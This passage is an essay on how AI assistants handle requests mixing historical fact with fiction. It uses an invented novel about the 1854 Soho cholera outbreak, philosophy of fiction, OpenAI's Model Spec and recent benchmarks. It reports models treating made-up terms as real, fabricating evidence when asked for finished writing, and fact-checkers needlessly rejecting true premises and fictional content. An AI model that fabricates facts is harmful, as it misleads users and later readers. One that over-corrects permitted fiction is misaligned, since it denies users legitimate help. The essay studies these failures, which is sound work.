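# How AI assistants should keep track of what is real when users mix history with fiction

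## What a mixed request is and what can go wrong

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to write historical novels, imagine wars that ended differently, talk with figures from the past, and look things up. Many do more than one in the same conversation. A mixed request is a request or conversation that asks for both fiction and facts about the real world. The assistant then has to invent freely inside the story and still tell the truth about the world outside it, and users often move between the two without saying so.

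A user might be writing a novel about the 1854 cholera outbreak in Soho, a district of London. Much of the material is real. The physician John Snow traced the outbreak to a water pump on Broad Street, and *Memorials to John Snow* (Snowise, 2021) puts the death toll at more than 600. The user then adds a fictional nurse, Eliza Marrable, who keeps a ledger of the deaths. The ledger is easy to believe in because Snow did work from a list of deaths. *Locating disease spread* recounts that the list came from the Registrar-General's office and that Snow used it to find out where the victims had lived.

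Some turns later the user asks, "Which other nurses kept ledgers like hers?" A novelist who needs more minor characters would be asking for more story, and the assistant should invent some colleagues for Eliza. But the same novelist may now want to know how nurses really worked in 1854. In that case the assistant should say so if it knows of no such ledger, and point to records that did exist. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes one example, the lists of deaths that the statistician William Farr published in his *Weekly Returns*.

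A fluent answer can mix history and fiction without showing which is which. Suppose it begins with Florence Nightingale, who did nurse cholera patients from Soho at the Middlesex Hospital that September, then describes Hannah Treadwell, a parish workhouse nurse the assistant has just made up. A user who wanted history now believes Treadwell existed, and the mention of Nightingale makes this easier to believe.

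The wording of the question raises the risk, since asking about "other nurses" assumes there were some. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, measured the effect of this kind of assumption. They built more than 60,000 plausible terms and names from pieces of real ones, keeping only those that never occur in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six small open models treated the made-up item as real 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Across all question types, the rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The benchmark covers technical terms, events, works and places but no people, so it applies to Eliza's colleagues only by analogy.

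AI assistants seem more likely to leave false claims unchallenged when the user demands a finished piece of writing. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, took about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge and worded each at five strengths, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged overall and 37–70% at the strongest wording. The researchers also read 240 failures by two of the models and found fabricated evidence in about 12%, nearly all of it where the user had asked for a written piece. A novelist who asks for an afterword, with references, on the ledger-keeping nurses of Soho is making the same kind of request. The tests date from December 2025, and newer models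 may do better.

### The basic terms

A stipulation is something that becomes true in a story because its author says so. "Eliza is a nurse in Soho" is a stipulation, so it is true in the story even if no hospital record lists her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019) describes the philosopher Harry Deutsch's account, in which stipulation is central to fiction because the author makes something up and gives it whatever properties the story needs.

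An assertion is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true of the real world and can be held to account for. "Snow traced the outbreak to the Broad Street pump" is an assertion when the assistant says it in answer to a history question. The same sentence has a different status when the novel's narrator says it. The philosopher John Searle held that novelists only pretend to assert, without intending to deceive, and that the difference lies in what the author is doing and cannot be identified from the text alone. AI developers' rules on honesty in fiction use much the same distinction. This is awkward for an assistant, which has to work out from the conversation whether the user wants an assertion or a pretended one.

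Fictional truth is what holds in a story, whether the author states it or only implies it. In an influential 1978 paper, the philosopher David Lewis suggested that we read sentences about fiction as if they began with "In the story". "Eliza keeps a ledger" is false of Victorian London, but "In the story, Eliza keeps a ledger" is true. Historical fiction complicates this because many of its sentences are true with or without the prefix. For example, Snow is a physician in the novel and was one in 1854. The philosopher Gregory Currie calls most fictional works "a patchwork of fiction-making and assertion", and that description fits historical novels better than most.

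Import means using facts about the real world to fill in what a story leaves unsaid. For example, a reader imports when they picture Eliza living under Queen Victoria, even though the novel never mentions a monarch. Philosophers disagree about whether readers should import the facts themselves (the Reality Principle) or what the author's community believed (the Mutual Belief Principle). Export means concluding that something is true of the real world because it is stated or implied in a story. A reader exports when they come away from the novel convinced that nurses in real London kept ledgers of the dead.

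Export is not a mistake in itself. Someone who learns from the novel that Broad Street had a pump has learned something true, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that historical novels depend on being more or less right about much of their setting. Readers therefore have reasonable grounds for trusting the background. But the novel presents an invented ledger in the same way as the real pump, so readers may believe that both existed.

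### Two opposite failures

A carry-over error presents something that is true only in the story as true of the real world. The assistant makes one when it offers the fictional Hannah Treadwell to a user who wanted history. That user is the first to be harmed, perhaps by putting her in an afterword and having to withdraw it. Later readers are in a worse position because they never saw the conversation, and nothing in the blog post or school project where they find Treadwell shows where she came from.

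Confusing fiction with fact can also harm real people and their descendants. Suppose the novel has a named member of the parish board, a man who really served in 1854, take a bribe to keep the pump open. The bribe is a plot device in the story, but if it is presented as fact, it accuses a man who cannot reply, and a great-granddaughter tracing her family may find it.

In 1980 the *Washington Post* published "Jimmy's World" as news, though the journalist Janet Cooke had largely made it up. The story won a Pulitzer Prize, which she later returned. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to show that people regard made-up work as fraudulent when its writer passes it off as fact. An assistant may not intend to deceive anyone, but a reader who trusts its answer about Treadwell is as misinformed as the *Post*'s readers were.

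The opposite failure is needless correction, where the assistant interrupts or flattens a story to correct something the user knows is invented. For example, the user asks for the scene in which Eliza first opens her ledger and gets a paragraph explaining that historians have no record of an Eliza Marrable. Nearly all of the harm falls on the user, whose scene is broken and time wasted. It may also cause harm later, because someone who has skipped ten pointless notes is likely to skip the eleventh, which might matter.

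Attempts to fix the first failure can cause the second. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, studied methods that pick out the assumptions behind a question and check each one before answering. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 96 of 100 false assumptions behind questions about cancer, but it accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple questions built from a database of facts, accepting 229 of 300 true assumptions. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to checkers rejecting whatever they cannot prove. They did not test fiction, but such a checker would object to Eliza every time she appeared, because no archive can confirm that she existed.

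How much this matters depends on how often users are actually wrong. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that about 13% rested on a false assumption. They then scored each method by

0.13 × V<sub>F</sub> + 0.87 × V<sub>T</sub>

where V<sub>F</sub> is its average mark, from 1 to 5, on questions with a false assumption and V<sub>T</sub> its average mark on the rest. With these weights, a method that gains a full point on false assumptions still loses overall if it gives up more than about 0.15 of a point elsewhere. Simply asking the model to answer, which lets most false assumptions through, came out best.

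That result is a good argument against correcting automatically, but it does not settle how an assistant should treat a mixed request, because the formula gives every lost point the same weight. A needless correction irritates one person once, whereas a carry-over error can spread to other people. The harm also depends on what was invented, and a made-up bribe does more harm than a made-up bonnet. In addition, the 13% comes from a small sample of general questions.

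### Details that nobody asked for

The user invented Eliza and knows she isn't real, but may mistake the assistant's own inventions for fact. When asked for a chapter about her, the assistant may write that she trained at a nursing school in Marylebone, that the school opened in 1849, and that a by-law forbade nurses to copy out the names of the dead. The user didn't ask for these details and has no reason to suspect them, because they read like research and the assistant has been including real facts about Soho all along.

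Filling in details the user leaves open is a normal part of writing fiction on request. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reproduces a 182-word prompt for a time-travel story in which the user specified the characters, the plot and even the purchase of a scarf, but left all the dialogue to the model. The model returned 679 words. The added material can hardly mislead anyone in a time-travel romance, but in a historical novel the same process produces dates, institutions and laws that a user could mistake for fact.

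*The Trade between Fiction and Reality*, a philosophy paper by Huemer, Molinari and Petrolini, compares the exchange between fiction and reality to trade between two countries. Some ideas pass through customs, as when a reader considers a novel's message and decides whether to accept it. Much else is smuggled, including details mentioned in passing that readers absorb without noticing. The paper relies on literary examples, such as the young readers of Goethe's *Werther* who copied its hero's clothes, and includes no measurements. But the comparison fits the Marylebone school rather well. Few users would question the name of the place where Eliza trained, though they might question a claim that she discovered the cause of cholera.

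An assistant therefore needs to know which details are invented and who introduced them. The user usually doesn't need to be reminded that Eliza is fictional, but may not find out that the by-law is fictional unless the assistant says so.

### How common requests for fiction are

The best public evidence on how often people ask for fiction comes from the same study. Gupta and colleagues analysed 573,453 English-language conversations from WildChat, which volunteers had held with free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. They first used a word list to filter out conversations that were probably about code, job applications and similar topics. They then gave a newer OpenAI model the first three exchanges of each remaining conversation and asked whether the user was requesting fiction. The model classified 195,271 conversations, or 34% of the total, as fiction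 requests. The three researchers also labelled 300 conversations by hand. They agreed with 97% of the model's fiction labels, and the model had identified 94% of the conversations they labelled as fiction.

The classifier was accurate, but it used a broad definition of fiction. The definition was "content that is imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", which includes role-play, erotica and alternate history, and the model was instructed to "err on the side of inclusiveness" when unsure. The worked example it received was just a question about a *Game of Thrones* character, "What if Arya was a Lady?"

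A few very heavy users also account for most of the figure. Two percent of the people who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations, and one of them restarted the same video-game story thousands of times. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%. An assistant may therefore handle a lot of fiction even if most of its users rarely ask for any. Neither percentage can be assumed to hold for all users today, because the data are more than two years old and the chatbots were hosted on Hugging Face, a site for people who work with machine learning.

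Nobody has yet counted mixed requests. The WildChat labels do not record whether a user who asked for a story also wanted facts, and a classifier that reads three exchanges would miss a question like the one about the ledgers if it came later. The conversations do show users putting real people into invented material. One user, with more than 900 conversations, included the actor Matthew Broderick in over 200 of them. Some were plainly stories, and others were requests for made-up journalism, including an article about Broderick's role as Holden Caulfield in a film of *The Catcher in the Rye*. There is no such film, but anyone who found the article without the prompt would have to know that already to recognize it as fiction.

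## Working out whether the user wants story or fact

The made-up article about Matthew Broderick and a chapter about Eliza Marrable both state untrue things confidently, but nobody would call the novelist a liar. The reason matters because an assistant has to decide when it may write as the novelist does.

### Why writing fiction is not lying

According to John Searle, anyone who really asserts a claim commits themselves to its truth, should be able to give evidence for it, and should believe it. A novelist only pretends to assert things, so takes on none of these obligations, and readers know the convention. David Lewis similarly wrote, in a passage that the philosopher Manuel García-Carpintero quotes in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, that the storyteller "purports to be telling the truth about matters whereof he has knowledge". This helps to explain why fiction can sound so much like research.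 When an assistant writes that Eliza's nursing school opened in 1849, it sounds as if it has looked up the date, because novels are written that way.

Not everyone accepts that pretending is the essential part of fiction. People also pretend to assert things when they are being ironic or doing an impression, and they aren't writing fiction. García-Carpintero contrasts Searle's view with a rival one, in which telling a story is an act in its own right, as asking a question is. In Gregory Currie's influential version, a fiction writer intends readers to make-believe what the text states, and to do so because they recognize that intention. This still depends on what the writer intends, but it puts more emphasis on what readers should do with the sentence, which suits an assistant better. Whether a language model can pretend is a hard question, but it can often infer from the conversation whether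 the user should imagine a sentence or believe it.

Some answers report what happens in a story, and these can be wrong even though the story is invented. García-Carpintero takes an example from Jane Austen's *Emma*. Nobody can fault Austen for writing that Emma Woodhouse had lived nearly twenty-one years, but a reader who reports that she is nearly fifty-one in the novel has made a mistake. Likewise, if the user asks when Eliza started her ledger and the date in chapter two was 3 September, the assistant should give that date. Inventing a new one would be an error, and reminding the user that Eliza never existed wouldn't help.

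### Whether novels contain real assertions

The narrator of the Soho novel might state, correctly, that the parish authorities took the handle off the Broad Street pump in September 1854. Philosophers, including Eva-Maria Konrad, have argued about whether a novelist who writes such a sentence is asserting it, or whether everything in a novel is fiction, even the true sentences.

On Currie's patchwork view, the sentence about the handle can be an assertion even though the one about Eliza's ledger is not. Searle also allowed for serious claims inside a novel, and gave the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. If the patchwork view is right, an author who gets the date of the handle wrong has told readers something false, and an assistant that drafted the sentence shares the responsibility.

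The opposite view is that a work of fiction is fiction throughout. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen hold that readers of fiction adopt a stance from which they cannot infer that a sentence is true or that its author believes it. For David Davies, a whole narrative is non-fiction if its author feels bound to include only events they believe happened, in the order they happened, and fiction if the author puts the storytelling first, even if the story follows real events. On these views, a wrong date may still be a flaw in a historical novel, but only as a matter of craft.

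Kathleen Stock takes a middle position, arguing that some passages in fiction are there for readers to believe as well as imagine, such as the comments on slavery and Christianity in *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. These passages still belong to the fiction because readers imagine them together with things they don't believe. Her view seems closest to how people read historical novels. For example, a reader imagines the whole scene of Eliza watching the workmen at the pump, and also believes the part about the pump.

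All these views agree that when a user steps outside the story to ask "Did they really take the handle off?", the assistant should give a factual answer. They differ over sentences that nobody has asked about. The patchwork view requires the assistant to get the background right as it writes, or to admit that it is guessing, while the other view leaves accuracy to the novelist. An assistant would do better to act on the patchwork view, because the worst that can happen is that it checks a date unnecessarily. But readers can't see where fact ends and invention begins, so the assistant has to keep track of that itself.

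Currie also held that a work of fiction can be true only by accident. If an archivist finds a real Soho nurse with a ledger, the novel is still fiction, because its author was making things up. But a story that comes from the author's memory of real events, even a repressed memory, is not fiction on his account. Similarly, a language model asked to make up a corrupt member of the parish board may give the name of a man who served on it, because the name was in its training data. The user has then unknowingly accused a real person of corruption.

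### OpenAI's rules on honesty and fiction

The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, contains a rule headed "Do not lie" (OpenAI, 2025). By default, the assistant should not mislead users, third parties or the developers who build applications on the model. The rule covers both making false statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. It also forbids white lies, so the assistant shouldn't promise a user who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will forgive them.

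In one worked example, a user writing a satirical news article asks for made-up government statistics. The model answer gives an unemployment rate of 2.3% and a 50% drop in inflation, and credits both to a Ministry of Finance. OpenAI comments that "it's not lying if the user doesn't have a reasonable expectation of truth".

Under another clause, the assistant should go along with role-play and creative work "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". The clause belongs to a section on neutrality, beside advice on moral questions and matters of taste, so it shouldn't be read as general permission to make things up. It lets a character in the Soho novel argue that cholera comes from bad air without the assistant adding the case for Snow, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant may invent a by-law.

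OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. The company's *Model Release Notes* list a December 2025 update with principles for users aged 13 to 17, and an August 2026 update that clarified how to handle false or unsupported premises. The assumption that other nurses kept ledgers is one such premise. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the company had reorganized the document around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The same revision added a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend.

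In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and practice. However, his review of the changes has a section on the rule against lying, so the 2025 wording may be out of date. The Spec is also a target that, as OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 text, its models did not yet fully meet.

### Does fiction override the rule or fall outside it?

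OpenAI's 2025 text contains an apparent conflict. It ranks OpenAI's instructions by authority, and context can implicitly override the weakest, called guidelines. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has implicitly permitted swearing. The honesty rule ranks one level higher, so only an explicit instruction can override it. But people often ask for fiction implicitly, such as by typing "Eliza heard the doctor's boots on the stairs" and waiting for the next line.

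If fiction is an exception to the honesty rule, the assistant needs explicit permission before it continues a story. Even "write chapter three" might not be enough, since nobody told the assistant to make up a nursing school. But the assistant needs no permission if fiction falls outside the rule. The rule is against misleading people, and a user who has just invented Eliza's visitor won't mistake the visitor's next remark for history.

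The second reading fits the text better. The satire example doesn't help choose between the two, because that user explicitly asked for made-up figures and would get them on either reading. The treatment of pleasantries is better evidence. The assistant may answer "How are you?" naturally, without being told to, as long as the reply is unlikely to make the user think the model is human. It may not tell a white lie, which is just as conventional, because a white lie works only if the listener believes it. OpenAI's test therefore seems to be whether someone will reasonably take the sentence as true, which is close to Currie's test for fiction.

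Under this reading, Eliza is less of a problem and her nursing school is more of one. A novelist who has been getting real streets and real death tolls from the assistant could reasonably expect the school to be real too. If so, the honesty rule applies to the school even in a chapter the novelist asked for, and letting them go on believing it existed comes close to lying by omission. The assistant has to judge each claim by what its reader will expect, even when the conversation began with a story.

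The satire example also leaves a gap, because the rule protects third parties but OpenAI's comment addresses only what the user expects. Later readers of the Broderick article may well expect it to be true. Elsewhere in the Spec, OpenAI notes that using a model's output to mislead others may break its usage policies. That covers users who intend to deceive, but not a user who means no harm and posts the article without explaining where it came from.

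### The musket objection

A rule that works claim by claim is still hard to apply to historical fiction. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz reviewed an earlier version of the Model Spec and suggested a stricter default, under which the assistant would never state anything untrue unless the context gave the user reason not to expect the truth. One reader commented that such a default rules out fiction. The reader granted that "write a story" would count as permission, but thought the default would still make models less creative and less willing to speculate.

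The reader then gave the example of a historical novelist who might want to hear that a soldier can't reload a musket lying down, but not that the Duke of Wellington was at the other end of the field at that moment. Another novelist, whose book has magical weapons and a carefully researched battle, might want the reverse. The reader concluded that no rule works better than "figure out my intent and execute it".

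When a user says they are writing a historical novel, the assistant can infer that some facts matter to them, but not which ones. One novelist writing about the Broad Street cholera outbreak might delay the removal of the pump handle by a week to suit the plot but want the nursing to be exact. Another might want every date correct but give a fictional parish nurse far more freedom than a real one would have had.

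Users leave clues about what they intend. Someone who writes "I've moved the handle to the 15th" has changed the date on purpose and needs no correction. Someone who asks how nurses washed the bedding probably wants the facts about nursing. If the conversation gives no clue, the assistant can ask once, near the start, which parts have to be accurate. If it suspects the user has made a mistake, it can write the scene as requested and mention the possible mistake in a single line afterwards, where the user can easily ignore it. Searle thought that authors and readers rely on a similar understanding about how far a story departs from reality. If Holmes and Watson took an impossible route from Baker Street to Paddington, he wrote, we would know that Conan Doyle had blundered, even though Dr Watson never existed.

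An assistant's corrections can also be wrong. Loading a musket lying down was slow and awkward, but light infantry sometimes did it, so an assistant that told the novelist it was impossible would have added an error to the book.

### A procedure for reading a request

The assistant can begin by asking whether the answer would be the same if the story did not exist. The number of people who died in Soho would be the same, so a question about it calls for fact. A question about the colour of Eliza's ledger calls for story, because only the story determines the answer. "Could a workhouse nurse usually write?" calls for fact even when the user asks it between two chapters. So does "Would fewer people have died if the handle had come off a week earlier?", but OpenAI lists historical counterfactuals among the questions that have no definite answer, and the assistant should tell the user that this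 question has none.

This test gives no clear result for "Which other nurses kept ledgers like hers?", because "hers" refers to someone who exists only in the story. The test also works poorly when the novel has changed a fact. If the author has changed the date the handle was removed, "When did they take it off?" has one answer in the book and another in history.

In doubtful cases, it helps to consider what the user will do with the answer. The assistant can invent a name for the next chapter, but not for an afterword, a school essay or a family tree. A request for references usually points to a use outside the story, though a novelist might want fake ones for mock-scholarly footnotes like those in Susanna Clarke's *Jonathan Strange & Mr Norrell*. The assistant should also follow OpenAI's advice on uncertainty and mention its doubts whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user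 does.

The assistant should also consider who else will read the answer, since later readers won't have seen the conversation. If a text looks like non-fiction and is likely to be shared, the assistant should make clear within the text whether it is fact or fiction.

The assistant then has five ways to respond.

| Response | When it fits | Example from the Soho novel |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the story | The answer depends on the story and will stay there | "What does Eliza write on the first page?" |
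| Answer as fact | The answer would be the same without the story, or the user will rely on it outside the story | "How did Snow find out where the victims had lived?" |
| Give both | Both readings are plausible and the second answer is short | "Which other nurses kept ledgers like hers?" |
| State an assumption | One reading is much more likely and a wrong guess is easy to put right | "I need three more doctors for the hospital scene" |
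| Ask | The readings lead to very different pieces of work | "Write the editor's introduction to Eliza's ledger" |

The editor in the last example could be another character or the novelist's real editor. If the assistant guessed wrong, it would waste a long piece of writing.

A small calculation shows why giving both answers is so often the best choice. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants fact, *C* the cost of a carry-over error, *N* the cost of a needless correction, and *b* the cost of making the user read a second answer. The expected costs are then:

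- story only: *p* × *C*
- fact only: (1 − *p*) × *N*
- both: *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that *C* is 9, *N* is 1 and *b* is 0.2. Answering only in the story is best when *p* is below about 2%, and answering only as fact is best when *p* is above 80%. Between those values, the assistant should give both. If the two errors are equally bad, with *C* also at 1, the range for giving both shrinks to between 20% and 80%. *b* also rises with repetition, so the assistant needs a record of what it has already explained.

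For the ledger question, the assistant might offer Hannah Treadwell as a newly invented character and add that it knows of no real Soho nurse who kept such a ledger.

OpenAI's examples help an assistant choose between stating an assumption and asking. If a user wants to know about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for the city in New York and mention that it can cover another Rochester. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, it should ask about him first, because a generic card would be of little use.

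In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI wants the assistant to lean towards treating earlier context as still relevant when it is unclear whether the user has changed the subject. This makes sense for instructions, since a novelist shouldn't have to repeat that the book is set in 1854. But if the assistant used the same rule to decide whether a question belongs to the story, it would answer every doubtful question with more fiction. The October 2026 revision offers a better guide. According to Mowshowitz, it tells the model to address the different possible meanings of an ambiguous question, if possible.

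When a conversation grows too long, ChatGPT may drop earlier parts of it, and the user may not know. If the message that introduced Eliza is gone, the assistant could mistake a question about her for one about a real woman. When an unfamiliar name turns up late in a long conversation, the assistant should consider that a dropped message may have introduced it as fictional.

### Role-play with historical figures in teaching

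A history teacher asks the assistant to play John Snow for a class of fourteen-year-olds. The role-play is fictional, but its purpose is factual because the teacher wants the class to learn what happened in Soho. Philosophers have long used a similar mixture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Berkeley's *Three Dialogues between Hylas and Philonous* as a work that people could class as both fiction and non-fiction, since Berkeley made up the conversation but wanted readers to accept the arguments in it.

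Some of the pupils' questions have answers in the historical record. If one asks whether removing the pump handle ended the outbreak, the assistant can stay in character and answer as Snow did in print, that cases had already fallen too far for anyone to tell. If one asks "Were you frightened?", the assistant has to guess, which does no harm unless a pupil quotes the guess in an essay as Snow's own words. Snow never identified the cholera germ, so if a pupil asks what it looks like, the assistant has to step out of the role to explain.

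Historical figures who were wrong are harder to play. In 1854 the statistician William Farr, like most medical authorities, still put much of the blame for cholera on bad air, and a convincing Farr would tell the class so. His answer would accurately reflect what Farr believed, but the class also needs to know that he was wrong about cholera. A novelist writing a scene for Farr presumably knows that the theory failed, but a fourteen-year-old may be meeting it for the first time. OpenAI's clause that the assistant should not impose an objective point of view in role-play is therefore a poor guide for a lesson.

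The teacher and the class may also expect different things. In a school application, the instructions are often in a developer message that pupils never see. If the developer tells the assistant to invent whatever it needs, that may count as an explicit override of the honesty rule, but the pupils still expect the truth. The principles for teenagers that OpenAI added in December 2025 call for transparency with them. They also rule out violent immersive role-play, which would restrict playing a soldier at Waterloo more than playing a London doctor.

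The assistant could tell the class at the start that it will follow the historical record for events but make up small talk and feelings. It should avoid inventing quotations, meetings or dates, since pupils are likely to write these down. When the record has no answer, it should leave the role for a sentence to say that nobody knows. Staying in character to avoid a question is risky. If a pupil asks about Eliza and "Snow" replies that he met no such nurse, the pupil learns an unchecked claim about the real man as fact.

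This advice is based on argument, not classroom trials. Teachers may find that frequent interruptions spoil the exercise, and some may prefer to save corrections for a discussion straight afterwards. That should work for small talk, but it is less safe for Farr's account of cholera, because a pupil who misses the discussion would go home believing the wrong explanation of what causes the disease.

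## Deciding what a story takes from the real past

An assistant that answers within a story still has to know what is true there, and authors leave most of it unsaid. Suppose the Soho novelist has written a scene where workmen take the handle off the Broad Street pump, and another, weeks later, where Eliza closes her ledger because nobody is dying any more. The novelist then asks, "In my book, was it the handle that ended the outbreak?" If nothing in the text settles this, the assistant has to import an answer from outside it. Philosophers have proposed rules for doing so, and the two best-known rules can give different answers to this question.

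### Lewis's analyses

In *Truth in Fiction*, Lewis (1978) treated the prefix "in the story" as an operator, a phrase that changes which possible worlds determine whether a sentence is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. "In the story, Eliza keeps a ledger" is true if she keeps one in certain possible worlds, and the difficulty is in picking the right ones.

Lewis picked the worlds where a narrator tells the story, in exactly the same words, as known fact, whereas the real novelist only pretends to report Eliza's life. There are many of these story worlds. For example, the novelist has never said whether Eliza has a sister, so she has one in some of them and none in others.

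Under the simplest rule, Analysis 0, a claim is true in the story only if it holds in every story world. That covers what the author states and whatever necessarily follows from it, but little else. The novel's text doesn't exclude a world where Queen Victoria died in 1850, so on Analysis 0 it isn't true in the story that Eliza lives during Victoria's reign.

Analysis 1 gives priority to the story worlds that are most like ours:

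A claim is true in a story if and only if some story world where the claim holds is more like the actual world than any story world where it fails.

A story's world is the real world, changed only as much as the story requires. Giving a nurse a ledger doesn't require a different monarch, so Victoria is still on the throne. One of Lewis's examples is that Sherlock Holmes lives nearer to Paddington Station than to Waterloo. Conan Doyle never says so, but the real Baker Street is nearer to Paddington.

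Analysis 2 starts from what people believed instead:

Belief worlds are the worlds where all the overt beliefs of the author's community are true. A claim p is true in a story if and only if, for every belief world, some story world where p holds is closer to it than any story world where p fails.

Analysis 2 starts from the world as the author and first readers overtly believed it to be, right or wrong, and changes it as little as the story requires. A belief is overt when nearly everyone in the community holds it, nearly everyone believes that nearly everyone holds it, and so on. Badura and Berto, in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, give the example of a medieval tale that never mentions astronomy. Under Analysis 2, the Sun goes round the Earth in that tale because its first audience took this for granted, whereas under Analysis 1 the Earth goes round the Sun.

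Lewis offered both analyses without choosing between them. One of his doubts about Analysis 1 was that it lets facts no author could know into the story. If purple gnomes were hiding somewhere in the real world, they would be in Holmes's world too. Another doubt came from "The Speckled Band", in which Holmes deduces that a Russell's viper climbed a rope. Real Russell's vipers can't climb ropes, so in the worlds closest to ours Holmes got the case wrong, but readers generally think he solved it.

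### What Lewis changed in 1983

Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, extended this approach. Influenced by the philosopher Kendall Walton, he came to see storytelling as a shared game in which the storyteller pretends to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. Students of history combine their sources, so an audience can combine stories too. A dragon in one tale can breathe fire because we have learned from other tales that dragons do. Likewise, a sequel about Eliza can take her ledger from the first book.

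Lewis also changed his mind about stories that contradict themselves. Dr Watson has a single war wound, which is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. No possible world fits both stories, so Lewis's analyses would make every claim about them true. To avoid this, he split such a story into consistent pieces. At first he counted a claim as true only if it was true in every piece, but this excludes some things the author plainly states. In 1983 he preferred to count a claim as true if it is true in at least one piece. It is then true that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not true that he has both.

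This rule is useful for long novels written over many sessions. If Eliza starts her ledger on 3 September in chapter two but 1 September in chapter nine, the assistant should point out both dates and ask which one to keep. It shouldn't explain the difference by assuming that she had two ledgers.

Lewis also considered characters who lie. In one song, the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman who boasts of being the best at everything. It is true in the song that Dave is lying. Similarly, if the novelist has Eliza falsely tell the parish that she trained under Florence Nightingale, then in the story she is lying and never had that training. Lewis admitted that he couldn't explain how pretending to pretend differs from just pretending, though listeners easily tell them apart.

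### Walton's props and principles

In *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990), Walton starts from children's games. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, a stump hidden in the bushes is a bear in the game, even before anyone finds it. The stump is a prop, a real object that determines what the players are supposed to imagine, given the rules of the game. For Walton, a novel is a prop too, and what is true in the story is whatever its readers are supposed to imagine.

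But readers don't have to imagine everything that is true in a story. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, the philosopher Stacie Friend takes up a careful version of Walton's test: a claim is true in the story if readers would have to accept it rather than its opposite once the question came up. Nobody needs to think about Gulliver's internal organs, but it would be absurd to deny that he has any. As far as Friend knows, though, Swift never mentions Gulliver's eye colour, so readers can imagine whatever colour they like.

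Walton called the rules that connect a prop with what is true in the story principles of generation. Some truths come more or less directly from the text. Call these p<sub>1</sub> … p<sub>n</sub>. Two principles then compete to generate the implied truths:

- Reality Principle: q is true in the story if and only if, were p<sub>1</sub> … p<sub>n</sub> the case, q would be the case.
- Mutual Belief Principle: q is true in the story if and only if the author's community mutually believes that, were p<sub>1</sub> … p<sub>n</sub> the case, q would be the case.

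Walton's Reality Principle corresponds to Lewis's Analysis 1 and his Mutual Belief Principle to Lewis's Analysis 2, though Walton's principles don't mention a narrator. Walton imagined a society that believes the Earth is flat, where someone tells a story about sailors who go far out to sea. The storyteller doesn't mention the shape of the Earth. Under the Reality Principle, the sailors are in no danger of falling off. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, there is a precipice somewhere ahead of them. Walton doubted that any single principle could cover every case.

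### When the cholera began to decline

To apply the Reality Principle to the pump, the assistant has to know what happened. Snow put his case to the parish's Board of Guardians on the evening of Thursday 7 September 1854, and the pump handle was removed the next day. Snow later counted the deaths and the "fatal attacks", meaning the people who fell ill on a given day and later died.

| Date in 1854 | Fatal attacks | Deaths |
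|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 56 | 3 |
| 1 September | 143 | 70 |
| 2 September | 116 | 127 |
| 3 September | 54 | 76 |
| 5 September | 36 | 45 |
| 7 September | 28 | 32 |
| 8 September (handle removed) | 12 | 30 |
| 10 September | 5 | 18 |
| 12 September | 1 | 6 |

New fatal attacks peaked a week before the pump handle came off on 8 September and had fallen by 80% by the 7th. Snow could date 571 of the 616 fatal attacks, and 516 of those (90%) began before the 8th. Some patients lingered, but 470 of the 616 had died by then. Attacks declined partly because people had fled. Snow wrote that more than three-quarters of the inhabitants had left the worst streets within six days.

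The modern study *The mortality rates and the space-time patterns of John Snow's cholera epidemic* gives 263 deaths for 1–3 September, slightly fewer than Snow's 273, but it also shows deaths rising sharply during those days.

In the popular account, which appears in *Lessons from cholera & Vibrio cholerae* (2011), cases start to decline once the pump handle is off. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (2022) contains both versions in consecutive sentences, first that removing the handle "halted the epidemic" and then that the epidemic was already in decline. Henry Whitehead, who had been a curate in the area during the outbreak, was already correcting the mistake in 1867 in *Remarks on the Outbreak of Cholera in Broad Street, Golden Square, London*, and he complained that people repeated it even at meetings of medical societies. It probably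 survives because it makes a better story. Prabhu (2021), in *John Snow and the Pump Handle of Public Health*, notes that the episode has the tidy quality of "a fable about science".

### What each principle makes true in the novel

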